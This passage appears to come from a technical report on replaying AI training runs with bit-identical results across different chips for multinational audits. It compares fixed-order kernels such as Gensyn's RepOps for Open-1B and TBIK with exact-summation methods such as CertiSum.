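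Their corrected model passed at least ten million trials in each format, which by their calculation puts the error rate below about 1.4 in a million for inputs drawn in the same way. This bound is a weak guarantee for a whole training run. A training step the size of Open-1B's needs about three multiplications per weight per token, or more than 10¹⁵ blocks of eight, and one wrong bit breaks a bitwise match. The real error rate is probably far lower, since the random inputs include extreme values that training seldom produces. Still, a member state that relies on such a model should test it on numbers from the actual run.

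### Fused operations and very small numbers

Chips also do a lot of arithmetic outside the matrix unit. A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c and rounds once at the end, whereas separate instructions round the product before adding c. With three significant decimal digits, for example, separate instructions for 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 round 1.0201 to 1.02 and return 0, while a fused multiply-add returns 0.0001.

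This hardly matters for 16-bit inputs to a matrix unit, because FP32 normally has room for the whole product. It matters more in the optimizer, which often works in FP32. In the AdamW update

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

a compiler can fuse the addition with the first product, with the second or with neither, which gives up to three different results. Two compilers with different habits can therefore produce different training states from identical gradients.

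Chips also differ in how they handle numbers close to zero. Floating-point formats store numbers below a certain size, called subnormals, with fewer significant digits. In FP16, this begins below 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006. The CDNA 2 matrix units replace subnormal inputs and results with zero when they work with 16-bit formats. Khattak and colleagues multiplied 2⁻²⁴ by 1 on these chips and got 0. CDNA 1, CDNA 3 and NVIDIA's units keep subnormals.

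Gradients are often small enough for this to matter. Xie and colleagues cite PyTorch's developers, who warn that FP16 training on CDNA 2 may fail to converge. The developers work around the problem by converting the numbers to BF16, which has a wider range, for the backward pass. A member state replaying such a run on other chips would have to repeat the conversion, even if those chips don't require it.

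Very large numbers cause differences less often. With BF16 inputs, Badash and colleagues had an NVIDIA chip compute 2¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸ + 2¹²⁷. The first two terms are too large for FP32, but the chip can exceed that range while adding, and it returned the correct 2¹²⁷. The MI300X turns products of this size into infinities, so according to the published models it would return "not a number".

### Functions, libraries and compilers

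Attention needs exponentials, and many models divide by square roots to keep activations at a steady scale. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic requires correctly rounded results for basic operations but lets makers approximate functions such as the exponential. NVIDIA's GPUs compute fast exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots using tables built into the chip. Cankaya found that the results differ from the correctly rounded ones by up to two units in the last place, where one unit is the gap between neighboring floating-point numbers. The results are the same every time on one chip, but the tables depend on the architecture.

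Software libraries also introduce differences. Many language models encode each token's position with sines and cosines, and Cankaya notes that their computed values depend on the math library. For a fraction of inputs, NVIDIA's GPU library and the usual CPU library can return different values, as can two versions of the same library. Compilers often have a "fast math" setting that allows rougher approximations. DeepSeek-V4's kernels are written in a language that follows strict IEEE rounding unless the programmer turns on fast math.

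A compiler can also merge operations into one kernel. When two operations run separately, the GPU often stores the result of the first in BF16 before the second reads it. A merged kernel can keep that result in FP32 and skip the rounding to BF16. This changes the numbers even if every multiplication and addition happens in the same order.

Random numbers should be easier to reproduce. Some runs use them during training, for example to switch off random parts of the model (dropout) or to decide whether to round a number up or down. The same seed gives the same random numbers only if both machines use the same generator and assign its output to the same places. Common generators work with integers, which any chip can compute exactly. Turning their output into numbers that follow a bell curve usually takes logarithms and square roots, so the results can again differ by rounding. Training software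 mainly needs these numbers for the initial weights, which the member state can copy from a checkpoint.

In Cankaya's inference tests on NVIDIA chips, number format made the largest difference, followed by attention software and then chip type. Batch size and tensor parallelism had smaller effects. A member state using the same chips as the original run but different attention software could therefore get results further from the original than one using the same software on a different NVIDIA chip. This rough ranking helps when choosing a tolerance.

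### What the standards leave open

Two chips can follow the same number-format specification and still return different bits for the same inputs. Recent NVIDIA and AMD chips support MXFP4, one of the MX formats specified by the Open Compute Project, an industry group. Rhyner and colleagues explain that the specification defines how to encode the numbers and what a sum of products equals mathematically. It recommends an FP32 result but leaves the precision of the intermediate totals, the rounding and the order of operations to the maker.

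Xie and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, handles these numbers. The unit adds the products exactly in groups of 16, multiplies each subtotal by its scales, and aligns four subtotals and the running total with 35 fraction bits. AMD need not do the same, and neither Xie and colleagues nor Khattak and colleagues tested CDNA 4, the AMD generation that supports MXFP4.

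Their models also leave out Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend chips. To match a run from one of these on another maker's hardware, a member state would need a full specification from the maker or a similar series of tests. Knowing that a chip multiplies in BF16 and adds in FP32 is not enough, because that description fits both the A100 and the H100, which can give different results.

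### Which chips developers use

Several leading developers have used more than one family of chips. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of training hardware in the descriptions, code and papers for 3,876 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They found signs of NVIDIA hardware for 1,581 models, and no sign of any particular chip for more than 40%.

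Public sources link both OpenAI and Anthropic to NVIDIA chips, TPUs and Trainium, but neither company discloses which hardware trained which model. Ríos and colleagues also list Meta as a user of Google and AMD chips, and Alibaba as a user of NVIDIA chips and its own. They do not count how many developers use several chip families.

Some models were trained on chips from more than one maker. Amazon used Trainium and NVIDIA hardware for Nova Pro, and the Chinese model ERNIE 3.0 Titan was trained on Huawei's Ascend chips and NVIDIA chips. DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on NVIDIA and Huawei hardware, after using only NVIDIA for V3. To replay such a run, a member state would need to know which chips did which part of the work. Developers seldom publish even the list of chips, so a joint project would have to make keeping a record of this a condition of the run.

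## First view: train so that every machine adds in the same order

This view holds that a replay on other hardware fails only because nobody planned for it. Most of the differences described so far arise because each machine adds numbers in the order that runs fastest on it. That order is largely set by software, so developers can agree on one order before training starts and make every machine follow it, including machines on which it is slow.

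Gensyn, the company behind Open-1B, is the main advocate and has a commercial interest in the idea. Gensyn's *Verde* describes a market for computing power that accepts anything "from data centers to Macbooks", where buyers need a way to check work done on strangers' machines. The network has its own digital token for payments, according to AAP's *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar*, a company announcement from December 2025. Gensyn therefore gains if customers decide that looser checks are inadequate. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* argues that looser checks are inadequate, at least for training, because small rounding differences would grow into significant deviations over a run.

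### From single operations to a whole run

The technology began with a narrower aim in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which was to let a client give the same training job to several companies and get the right result if at least one of them was honest. This works only if honest companies with different GPUs get identical bits, so *Verde* introduced RepOps ("reproducible operators"), a library that replaces the usual kernels with ones that add in a fixed order. The paper credits Microsoft's RepDL library, from 2023, as the first open-source work of this kind.

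In matrix multiplication, RepOps computes the output numbers in parallel and in any order, but adds the terms of each number's sum one at a time, from first to last. A 4,096 by 4,096 output contains almost 17 million such sums, enough to keep a large GPU busy despite the fixed order. Small matrices have too few. RepOps loses more speed on them because it cannot divide a sum among multiprocessors as a split-K kernel does. The library also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, so that the results don't depend on the tables built into a chip.

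The 2025 version handled only FP32 numbers and programs that ran on one GPU. Arun and colleagues tested it on three NVIDIA GPUs, the T4, RTX 3090 and A100, and left splitting work across several GPUs for later. Gensyn did this to train Open-1B, released in September 2026. Training took 27.8 days of computing on 48 H100s and covered 400 billion tokens.

### The rules behind Open-1B

Open-1B's kernels add numbers in the same order on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. Gensyn also fixes the size of the tiles in which a kernel adds, so a chip with more multiprocessors does not group the additions differently. A fixed order is not enough by itself, and Donaghy and colleagues describe several further rules.

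RepOps always multiplies and adds separately, so that no compiler can choose a fused multiply-add. It also replaces subnormals, which are very small numbers, with zero. Apple's GPUs already do this and RepOps cannot make them stop, so it makes NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors, which keep subnormals by default, do the same. Donaghy and colleagues treat it as a general principle that every machine should behave like the least capable one. A joint project that followed this principle would have to settle the list of machines before training, because it would be too late to change the rules if a member state later bought chips with some further limitation.

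Machines must also divide the same way when they compute an average. To divide by six, a CPU performs a correctly rounded division, but the same line of code on an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a stored value of 1/6. The results can differ in the last digit unless the divisor is a power of two. For example, with three significant decimal digits, 2 / 3 gives 0.667, but 2 × 0.333 gives 0.666. Open-1B's cluster averaged gradients over six micro-batches per GPU and six servers, so this difference would have affected nearly every step. Both the cluster and the replay software therefore multiply by the same stored value.

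For random numbers, the usual generators keep an internal state that changes with every draw, and an NVIDIA GPU spreads the draws over thousands of threads. The number that ends up in a given place then depends on how the chip divided the work. RepOps computes each random value directly from the seed and the value's position:

value at position i = f(seed, i)

Any machine can compute the millionth random value without computing the earlier ones. Open-1B needs this mainly for its initial weights, because its recipe has no dropout. The recipe also avoids stochastic rounding, which rounds numbers up or down at random and is a common remedy for instability in low-precision training.

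The largest matrix products in Open-1B do not depend on the order of addition. The model's attention and feed-forward layers multiply 8-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits, so neither the order nor the design of the matrix unit can change the result. A sum over all 16,384 tokens of a micro-batch stays below 270 million, which fits in a 32-bit integer because its limit is about 2.1 billion. One part of the attention calculation, which often uses atomic additions, adds its terms as 64-bit integers in a fixed unit for the same reason. Open-1B is partly an example of exact summation, which other researchers apply to the whole calculation.

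### A data order that does not depend on the cluster

To keep the batches the same for any number of GPUs, Gensyn defines one long stream of passages before it divides anything.

Three random generators, all set by the run's seed, determine the stream. One chooses which source, such as web pages or code, supplies the next document. Another shuffles the files within each source, and the last shuffles the documents within each file. The software joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into numbered passages W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. Each passage has 4,097 tokens because the model reads 4,096 and predicts the token after each one. This procedure does not use the number of machines. Gensyn had to avoid Python's built-in way of turning a source's name into a number, because it produces a different number each time the program starts.

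The software then assigns passages to GPUs. With R GPUs, GPU number r takes every passage whose number leaves remainder r when divided by R. GPU 0 takes W₀, W₄₈, W₉₆ and so on in a cluster of 48, and W₀, W₂₄, W₄₈ and so on in a cluster of 24. Both clusters use the same 1,152 passages in a typical step, but they put them into different micro-batches, so the cluster of 24 would add the gradients in different groups. Donaghy and colleagues are right that the run can move to a different number of GPUs without disturbing the data, but the new cluster also has to reproduce the old cluster's grouping to get the same weights.

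### How one machine replays the work of 48

The audit software does this by playing every GPU of the original cluster in turn. Open-1B's cluster had six servers with eight GPUs each. Every server held a full copy of the model, with the storage divided among its GPUs, and the gradients came together in three stages:

1. Each GPU added up the gradients of its own micro-batches, one after another. There were four micro-batches per GPU at the start of the run, six for most of it and twelve at the end.
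2. Each server added the totals of its eight GPUs in ascending order, from GPU 0 to GPU 7.
3. The servers combined their totals in pairs, then combined pairs of pairs, as in the recursive-doubling all-reduce.

Gensyn had to write its own collectives for the last two stages, because the order in which NCCL adds depends on the cluster. When the engineers added the same gradients on a single device, the result matched NCCL's to about one part in 10¹¹ but not in every bit. In Gensyn's version of the exchange within a server, the GPUs first send each other the pieces to be added, without doing any arithmetic. Each GPU then adds the received pieces in ascending order.

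An auditor's machine needs no collectives, because it computes everything itself. In this example, there are two servers with two GPUs each, and the machines again keep only three significant decimal digits. Each GPU has two micro-batches. The table shows the gradient of one weight, leaving out the averaging.

| GPU played | Gradients of its micro-batches | GPU's total | What the auditor's machine does with the total |
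|---|---|---|---|
| Server A, GPU 0 | 600, 400 | 1000 | Starts server A's total at 1000 |
| Server A, GPU 1 | 1, 3 | 4 | 1000 + 4 → 1000; server A is complete |
| Server B, GPU 0 | 2, 2 | 4 | Starts server B's total at 4 |
| Server B, GPU 1 | 3, 1 | 4 | 4 + 4 = 8; server B is complete; 1000 + 8 → 1010 |

The result is 1010, the same as on the cluster. If the auditor's machine had added the eight gradients from first to last, every number after the first two would have been too small to change the total. The result would have been 1000, and an honest run would have failed the check.

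With Open-1B's six servers, the last stage is

((g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃)) + (g₄ + g₅)

where each g is the total of one server. The audit software does not have to wait for all six. When it finishes a server, it checks whether it already holds a total for a group of the same size. If so, it adds the two and looks for a match for the larger group. This works like carrying in binary counting, and it keeps memory use low. One full set of gradients for 1.61 billion weights takes about 6.4 GB in FP32, so holding a separate set for each of the 48 GPUs would take more than 300 GB. The software needs only a few sets at a time and can move the idle ones to disk.

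After the last addition, the machine applies the optimizer to get the new state. The auditor compares this state with the original using a state hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any bit of the state changes. During training, every GPU hashed its share of the weights, optimizer averages and gradients after each step, along with the passages it had processed. Gensyn published these hashes, so the auditor can tell whether a step matches without having the original state from the end of that step.

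The auditor needs a saved state to start from. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so to check step 150, the auditor has to start from the checkpoint at step 100 and replay the steps in between. Donaghy and colleagues hope many volunteers will share this work.

A member state could use the same algorithm on more than one chip. Suppose it has three servers with eight GPUs each. The first could do the work of original servers 0 and 1 in turn, the second that of 2 and 3, and the third that of 4 and 5. Each would add its two totals, and the servers would then combine the three results in the original pairing. The sums would be identical to those of the 48-GPU run, and each step would take roughly twice as long as on a full-sized cluster of similar chips. However, the member state cannot let its software divide the batch afresh among the 24 GPUs.

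### How much Open-1B demonstrates

The audit software runs on NVIDIA GPUs, x86 processors (the usual kind in servers and PCs), ARM processors and Apple's chips. This range is wider than most joint projects would need, and these machines differ more from one another than two generations of NVIDIA GPU do. But Donaghy and colleagues give no results from completed audits, and the replays they do report ran on the original cluster. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and each time the engineers restarted it from a checkpoint and compared the state hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. These comparisons test whether the cluster, including its collectives, is deterministic, but not whether a replay on different hardware would match.

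Rhyner and colleagues accept that Open-1B's method works across different hardware but point out that nobody has reported a replay on a different number of devices. The published algorithm gives good reason to expect such a replay to succeed. A member state considering the method should still ask for a demonstration on its own chips. Replaying a few steps would cost little compared with the training run, and doing so at the start of the project would leave time to change the software.

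Open-1B is also a small model with a simple layout. Its cluster used only data parallelism, with the model's storage spread across each server, so the audit algorithm covers only sums over the batch. Models with hundreds of billions of weights also need tensor parallelism, which splits the sums inside the matrix products.

### One tree for split matrices

Zhang and colleagues apply the fixed-order idea to these sums. Their tree-based invariant kernels (TBIK) use the fact that a GPU already computes a long sum in blocks, called tiles. Suppose a sum has eight tiles with subtotals k₁ to k₈. TBIK always adds them as

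((k₁ + k₂) + (k₃ + k₄)) + ((k₅ + k₆) + (k₇ + k₈))

One GPU can compute the whole expression. Two GPUs can each compute four tiles and their sum, then add the two results. Four GPUs can each take one pair. The additions are the same in every case, and only which GPU performs them changes.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the order stays the same if the number of GPUs is a power of two and the tiles divide evenly among them. The number of tiles need not be a power of two. For example, a sum of 6,144 terms in tiles of 256 has 24 tiles, which the kernel can first add in groups of three, leaving eight subtotals for the tree. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own all-reduce for the step between GPUs because NCCL's tree becomes a chain inside a single server.

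TBIK handles only the matrices whose split divides a sum into parts. For the rest, Zhang and colleagues use the batch-invariant kernels of Thinking Machines Lab, which compute each text's results in the same way whatever else is in the batch. They tested the combination on mathematics problems, using four degrees of tensor parallelism and three batch sizes. With ordinary BF16 software, Qwen3-8B gave twelve different answers to the average problem from the AIME 2024 competition, one for each set-up. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to about eight. Adding TBIK reduced it to one, and made the model's probabilities identical in every bit.

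TBIK was designed to solve a practical problem in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another trains the model on them. The two programs often use different degrees of tensor parallelism, and the mismatch between their probabilities can destabilize training. With TBIK, the probabilities from a generating program on four GPUs exactly matched those from a training program without tensor parallelism. A small model trained this way solved 73% of test problems, compared with 60% for one trained with ordinary BF16 software. Because fixed-order kernels are useful even to developers who have no interest in audits, somebody is more likely to maintain them.

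Two gaps remain for a member state. The training program did not split its matrices, so the experiment did not test the backward pass under tensor parallelism. TBIK gave consistent answers on two types of NVIDIA GPU, the L40S and the RTX PRO 6000, but Zhang and colleagues report the tests on each type separately and do not show that the two types agree with each other.

Other systems fix the order of addition to handle other kinds of change. The table follows a comparison by Rhyner and colleagues. It includes EasyScale, which allows the number of GPUs to change during training, and IsoExec, from the SkyRL team. A dash means the system does not address that point.

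| System | Batch size | Degree of data parallelism | Degree of tensor parallelism | Type of hardware | Covers the backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| TBIK | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – |
| IsoExec | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – |
| EasyScale | No | Yes | – | NVIDIA GPUs only | Yes |
| RepDL | Partly | – | – | Partly | Partly |
| Open-1B | – | Partly | – | Yes | Yes |

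None of these systems covers context parallelism, and none combines tensor parallelism with a change of hardware. In principle, a project could use a fixed tree within each matrix product and Gensyn's fixed order for the batch, but somebody would have to build that combination before the run. Compiler support may make this easier. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a way to enforce a fixed tree in the compiler of Triton, a language for GPU kernels, so that programmers don't have to arrange it by hand in every kernel. On the GB300 and H100, 19 of 27 kernels came within 10% of the speed of versions with a free order.

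### Who controls the library

RepOps is proprietary. Gensyn's *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*, the documentation for a related product that runs finished models, says that the scripts are open source but that some components come from Gensyn's servers under the company's own licence. This is awkward for a state that suspects tampering, because if the original cluster and the replay run the same closed program, any hidden behavior in it will appear on both sides and the hashes will match.

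The problem is with RepOps, not the method. Gensyn has published the rules in enough detail for others to follow many of them, and RepDL shows that an open library is possible. A joint project could require access to the source code before using RepOps. Better still, a member state could write its own kernels to the same rules. If its kernels produced the same bits as RepOps, the state would have evidence about the library as well as the run.

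The exact software version also matters. Gensyn changed the output bits of one normalization kernel in version 0.6.0 of its software for running models, and warns that some records made with version 0.5.0 may fail a check with a later version. A training audit may happen years after the run, so each member state should keep its own copy of the complete software from the start.

Support for AMD chips and Google's TPUs is also an open question, since Gensyn lists neither for its audits. The rules aren't specific to NVIDIA, and Gensyn includes Apple's GPUs, which suggests that it can adapt the rules to another maker's design. But each new type of chip needs its own kernels, and one operation that rounds differently is enough to make every later step fail to match.

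### When chips round differently

The main technical objection is that a fixed order guarantees the same bits only if every chip also rounds the same way. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and they limited the first version of RepOps to FP32 because NVIDIA's GPUs generally follow the IEEE 754 standard for that format. Rhyner and colleagues argue that the assumption fails for the low-precision matrix products that dominate modern training, because the makers' matrix units round intermediate results differently.

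Open-1B avoids this by using integers for most of its matrix products. Some parts of the model remain in BF16, and RepOps probably computes these in the ordinary arithmetic units instead of the matrix units. That would be consistent with the speed of an all-BF16 version, which was about twelve times slower than standard software on one server. The assumption can therefore hold for a whole run if the designers choose arithmetic that suits it.

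That choice changed Open-1B's training loss, which ended about 0.2 away from that of a BF16 version with the same recipe, on a final value of about 2.6. Using 8-bit integers also made training unstable, and the engineers had to fix this without stochastic rounding. In an early attempt, the scale factors that convert weights to integers drifted until the gradients grew more than a thousandfold. They fixed this by recomputing the scales from the weights at every step, which is deterministic. Nobody has shown that the same recipe works for a model a hundred times larger.

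For a project that wants ordinary BF16 training on matrix units, fixing the order of addition should be enough to move its run between chips whose matrix units match, such as the H100 and B200, but not to an A100 or an AMD chip.

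## Second view: make the sums exact so that order does not matter

Other researchers prefer to compute each sum exactly and round only at the end, rather than fix the order of additions so that every machine rounds at the same points. An exact sum has the same value in any order and on any chip, so two machines get the same result as long as they round it the same way.

In the earlier example, four GPUs had gradients of 1000, 4, 4 and 4. With three significant digits, a ring returned 1000 or 1010, depending on where it started. If the GPUs keep a fourth digit until all the numbers are added, every order gives 1012, which rounds to 1010.

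The final rounding needs a precise rule. Software often rounds a total to FP32 and then to BF16, and rounding twice can give a different result from rounding once. In decimal, 1.0149 rounds directly to 1.01 at three digits, but rounding it first to 1.015 and then to three digits gives 1.02. If everyone follows the same rule, a member state can let its software redivide the batch among 24 GPUs, use any collective, and split the sums within each chip in any way. Differences in how AMD's and NVIDIA's matrix units round would also stop mattering, because the sums inside them would need no rounding.

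### Long accumulators and why they seemed too slow

The classic way to do this is the long accumulator, which the mathematician Ulrich Kulisch proposed. It is a fixed-point number with enough binary digits on both sides of the point to hold any sum of products. For 64-bit inputs, Kulisch's version has 4,288 bits. *Reproducible and Accurate Matrix Multiplication* (Iakymchuk, Defour and colleagues, 2016) points out that the accumulator takes a lot of memory, and that each number has to go to a different part of it depending on the number's size, which suits parallel hardware badly. According to *Design-space exploration for the Kulisch accumulator*, makers of general-purpose processors never adopted the idea because it seemed too slow or too expensive.

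ExBLAS, a library of exact routines, uses the long accumulator as little as possible. The rounding error of an addition is itself a floating-point number, which a few extra operations can recover. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 gives 1000 and an error of 4. The library keeps several of these errors in the chip's fastest memory and sends only what doesn't fit there to the long accumulator. Summing long lists of numbers this way took almost no extra time, because ordinary summation leaves much of a processor's arithmetic capacity unused. Matrix multiplication uses most of that capacity, and the exact version by Iakymchuk and colleagues was up to 12 times slower than ordinary software on an NVIDIA GPU and up to 16 times slower on an AMD one.

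Demmel and Nguyen (2013), in *ReproBLAS*, called exact arithmetic "unacceptably expensive" and used a method that gives a reproducible but inexact total, which is enough for a replay. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) describes how the software lines up all the numbers by place value, as in written addition, and cuts them into vertical slices. It adds the leftmost slice exactly, and perhaps the next one or two, and ignores the digits further to the right. The cuts depend only on the largest number in the list, so every machine makes them in the same places and gets the same total in any order. A later version, in *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation* (Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen, 2020), needs about nine floating-point operations and three bitwise operations per number, compared with one addition in ordinary summation.

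*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) applies a similar trick to the backward pass of attention, where ordinary kernels often use atomic additions. Before the GPU starts adding, every part of it computes the same upper limit for the total and uses that limit to derive a grid of evenly spaced values. Each part then rounds its contribution to the grid, and the GPU adds the contributions as integers in whatever order they arrive. On an H100, this was as fast as the ordinary kernels. But the matrix unit has already rounded the contributions in its own way, so another maker's chip could start from slightly different numbers. For results to match across makers, the matrix unit must also sum its products exactly.

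### Four-bit numbers as integers

Wide accumulators are necessary because the numbers in a sum can differ enormously in size. In very narrow formats they differ much less. CertiSum, which Rhyner and colleagues published in November 2026, relies on this smaller range. It trains models in MXFP4, and the FP32 total that the chip keeps anyway is wide enough for most of its sums.

FP32 has 24 significant bits, so it can represent every integer up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. An FP4 number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, times the scale of its block. Counted in halves, these are the integers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. Scales are powers of two, so if CertiSum takes half of the smallest scale in a row of the matrix as its unit, every number in the row is a whole number of units. For two rows x and y with units λₓ and λᵧ,

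Σ xₖyₖ = λₓλᵧ Σ aₖbₖ

where all the aₖ and bₖ are integers. CertiSum then tries to establish that

T = Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

This condition is the certificate. However the chip orders and groups the additions, each intermediate total is a sum of some of the aₖbₖ, so it is an integer no larger than T. FP32 can hold it exactly and the chip has nothing to round. A small final result would not be enough, because large positive and negative products can cancel after an earlier total has already lost digits. (A second check makes sure that the unit itself is neither too large nor too small for FP32.)

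If all the scales are equal, no product exceeds 12 × 12 = 144 units, so at least 2²⁴ / 144, or about 116,500, products fit below the limit. Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues (2026) derive the same figure in *AWE*. Sums in training usually have a few thousand terms, or tens of thousands for some gradients, so they would all stay below the limit.

Unequal scales use up this room quickly. Suppose that one block has a scale 2⁸ times larger than the others, at the same place in both rows. Its numbers can reach 12 × 256 = 3,072 units, and a product can reach 3,072² = 9,437,184. One such product is below the limit, but two add up to 18,874,368, and FP32 numbers of that size are 2 apart. If another block contributes two products of 1 unit each, the order matters again:

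| Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|
| Large products first, then 1, then 1 | 18,874,368 |
| 1 + 1 first, then the large products | 18,874,370 |

The argument also assumes that a matrix unit returns the exact total whenever FP32 can hold it, which the H100's FP8 unit would not do. The tests by Xie and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips keep more than enough bits for MXFP4, but makers don't promise this. Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026) rely on the same property in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, and note that NVIDIA's documentation doesn't give the precision of these additions on the B200 and B300. They found no errors on a B200 with FP8 inputs and totals as large as 2²⁴, but did not test a B300. Rhyner and colleagues recommend testing the assumption on every platform, which a member state could do before training starts.

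### Checking a sum without computing it again

Computing T directly for every sum would take as much work as the matrix multiplication itself. CertiSum usually gets by with an upper bound. While it converts each row to MXFP4, it records the sum L of the absolute values, the largest absolute value M and the sum Q of the squares. For any two rows,

T ≤ min(LₐM_b, MₐL_b, √(QₐQ_b))

The first expression holds because no number in row b is larger than M_b. The second is the same with the rows exchanged, and the third is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Checking one output takes the same few operations however long the rows are.

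The row bound can be far too high. If it fails, CertiSum applies the same formulas block by block. If that fails too, it computes T with a second matrix multiplication in which all the signs are positive. A small example uses the rows a = (12, 1, 1, 1) and b = (1, 1, 1, 12), with blocks of two numbers instead of 32.

| Bound | Information used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Row | L, M and Q for each whole row | 147 |
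| Block | L, M and Q for each block | about 34 |
| Tight | Every product | 26 |

The row bound has to allow for the two 12s being multiplied together, which the block bound can rule out because they are in different blocks.

The second multiplication might also round, but this can't produce a false pass. Its terms are never negative, so once a running total has reached 2²⁴ units, later additions can't bring it below that. CertiSum also allows a small margin for the final conversion to BF16.

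Over 200 steps of training Qwen3-8B on web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication outputs needed at most 24 bits to be exact regardless of the order of addition. Most sums in an ordinary MXFP4 run are therefore probably exact already. This is little help to a member state, however, because the remaining 0.8% are enough to break a bitwise match.

That percentage also makes the job look easier than it is, because it counts outputs rather than work. CertiSum doesn't attempt the check for attention or for nearly all the weight gradients, where it would rarely succeed. For those, it uses slower exact kernels from the start. These kernels do 46–68% of the multiplication work in a training step, which helps explain why CertiSum makes a step with larger inputs take about 12–60% longer.

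### Exact repair and exact merging

If an output fails all the checks, CertiSum recomputes it in one of three ways. It can split the sum into pieces short enough to pass the checks and combine them exactly. It can also add the products in FP64, after checking that 53 significant bits are enough. As a last resort, it uses a long accumulator. Because 4-bit numbers and their scales cover a limited range, 576 bits (18 words of 32 bits) are enough for a sum of any practical length, compared with 4,288 bits for Kulisch's accumulator. In the layers that use the fast route, fewer than 1% of the outputs had to be recomputed.

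A sum that spans several GPUs must also stay unrounded until the end. Suppose one GPU's part is 2²⁴ + 1 units and another's is −2²⁴. The exact total is 1, but if the first GPU rounds its part to FP32 before sending it, the 1 disappears and the total is 0. In CertiSum, the GPUs therefore exchange exact integers in a common unit, after checking that the absolute values of all the parts add up to less than 2³¹ for 32-bit integers or 2⁵³ for FP64. The collective can then use a ring, a tree or any other algorithm without changing the total.

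With exact sums, the correct output doesn't depend on anyone's code, as it would with a proprietary library of fixed-order kernels. It is the exact sum of known products, rounded by a published rule. A suspicious member state can therefore take the 4-bit inputs of any output and check the result with ordinary large-integer arithmetic on a CPU.

### Keeping the terms the same

Exact addition helps only if both machines add the same numbers, and splitting a matrix differently can change its MXFP4 blocks and therefore those numbers. CertiSum therefore assigns each number to a block by its position in the full matrix and requires every split to fall between blocks. A dimension of 4,096 has 128 blocks, which divide evenly among 2, 4 or 8 GPUs. Three GPUs would have to take 43, 43 and 42 blocks. The same rule applies to the tokens in a micro-batch, because weight gradients use blocks of 32 tokens.

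Attention is harder because the running maximum that ordinary software subtracts depends on the order of the tokens. CertiSum instead derives a fixed reference from particular blocks of the passage and skips blocks whose scores are too far below it. It then computes the sums in the numerator and denominator of the attention formula exactly, and rounds only once, after the division.

Everything outside these sums still has to give the same bits on every chip. Rhyner and colleagues use shared lookup tables for position encodings and for the function between a layer's matrix multiplications, and calculate the logarithms in the loss on the CPU. The exponentials in attention are easier to match across chips because CertiSum immediately rounds them to 4 bits. AMD's built-in exponential is good enough because it leads to the same 4-bit value in every possible case, while the NVIDIA version compares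 the input with a list of thresholds. The norm for gradient clipping needs either an exact sum or a fixed order. These measures resemble the rules behind Open-1B.

### The tests on AMD and NVIDIA chips

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and on NVIDIA's GB200, first with one GPU of each type and then with four. They did this once with web text and once with source code. The losses on the two chips matched bit for bit at every step. Fingerprints of the intermediate results also matched, as did hashes of the final weights and optimizer averages. With the makers' own MXFP4 libraries, the losses differed between the two chips from the first step onward.

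They also changed the layout during a run, but only on the MI350X. Every 40 steps, the run stopped at a checkpoint and continued in another layout:

| Stretch | GPUs | Layout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Undivided |
| 2 | 4 | Data parallelism (DP4) |
| 3 | 2 | Context parallelism (CP2) |
| 4 | 4 | Tensor parallelism (TP4) |
| 5 | 2 | Data parallelism (DP2) |

The losses and saved training states were identical to those of a run that stayed on one GPU. The same software without exact sums diverged at the first step after the first change.

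This is the strongest published evidence that a training run can move between different makers' chips and between layouts with bit-for-bit identical results, and unlike the evidence from Open-1B, it comes from replays on different hardware. But the tests are very small. At 4,096 tokens per step, each run on the two makers' chips covered about 0.8 million tokens and the run with changing layouts covered 3.3 million, while a single step of Open-1B covers 4.7 million. No test used more than four GPUs, so none involved many servers, a pipeline or the faulty chips that turn up in large clusters.

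No test changed both the maker and the way the sums were split at the same time. In the comparison of makers, the four-GPU runs used a form of tensor parallelism that gives each GPU whole sums, and even the makers' ordinary libraries gave the same losses on one GPU as on four. The run with changing layouts reused that set-up, so its TP4 stretch may not have split any sums, although data and context parallelism did. The proof covers changing maker and layout together, which a member state would need to do, but the state should test this on a few steps first.

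### Wider formats and larger models

A joint project may not want to train in 4 bits. Rhyner and colleagues expect their method to carry over to the 6-bit format MXFP6 and to NVFP4, NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, but have built neither version. They also consider MXFP8, whose wider numbers would fail the check more often. With MXFP4, the sum of a block of 32 products fits in 13 bits plus a sign. For a block of 8-bit numbers, *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026) gives 43 bits for the E4M3 format and 73 for E5M2, which has a wider range. Neither fits in FP32, so more of the computation would have to run on the slow exact kernels.

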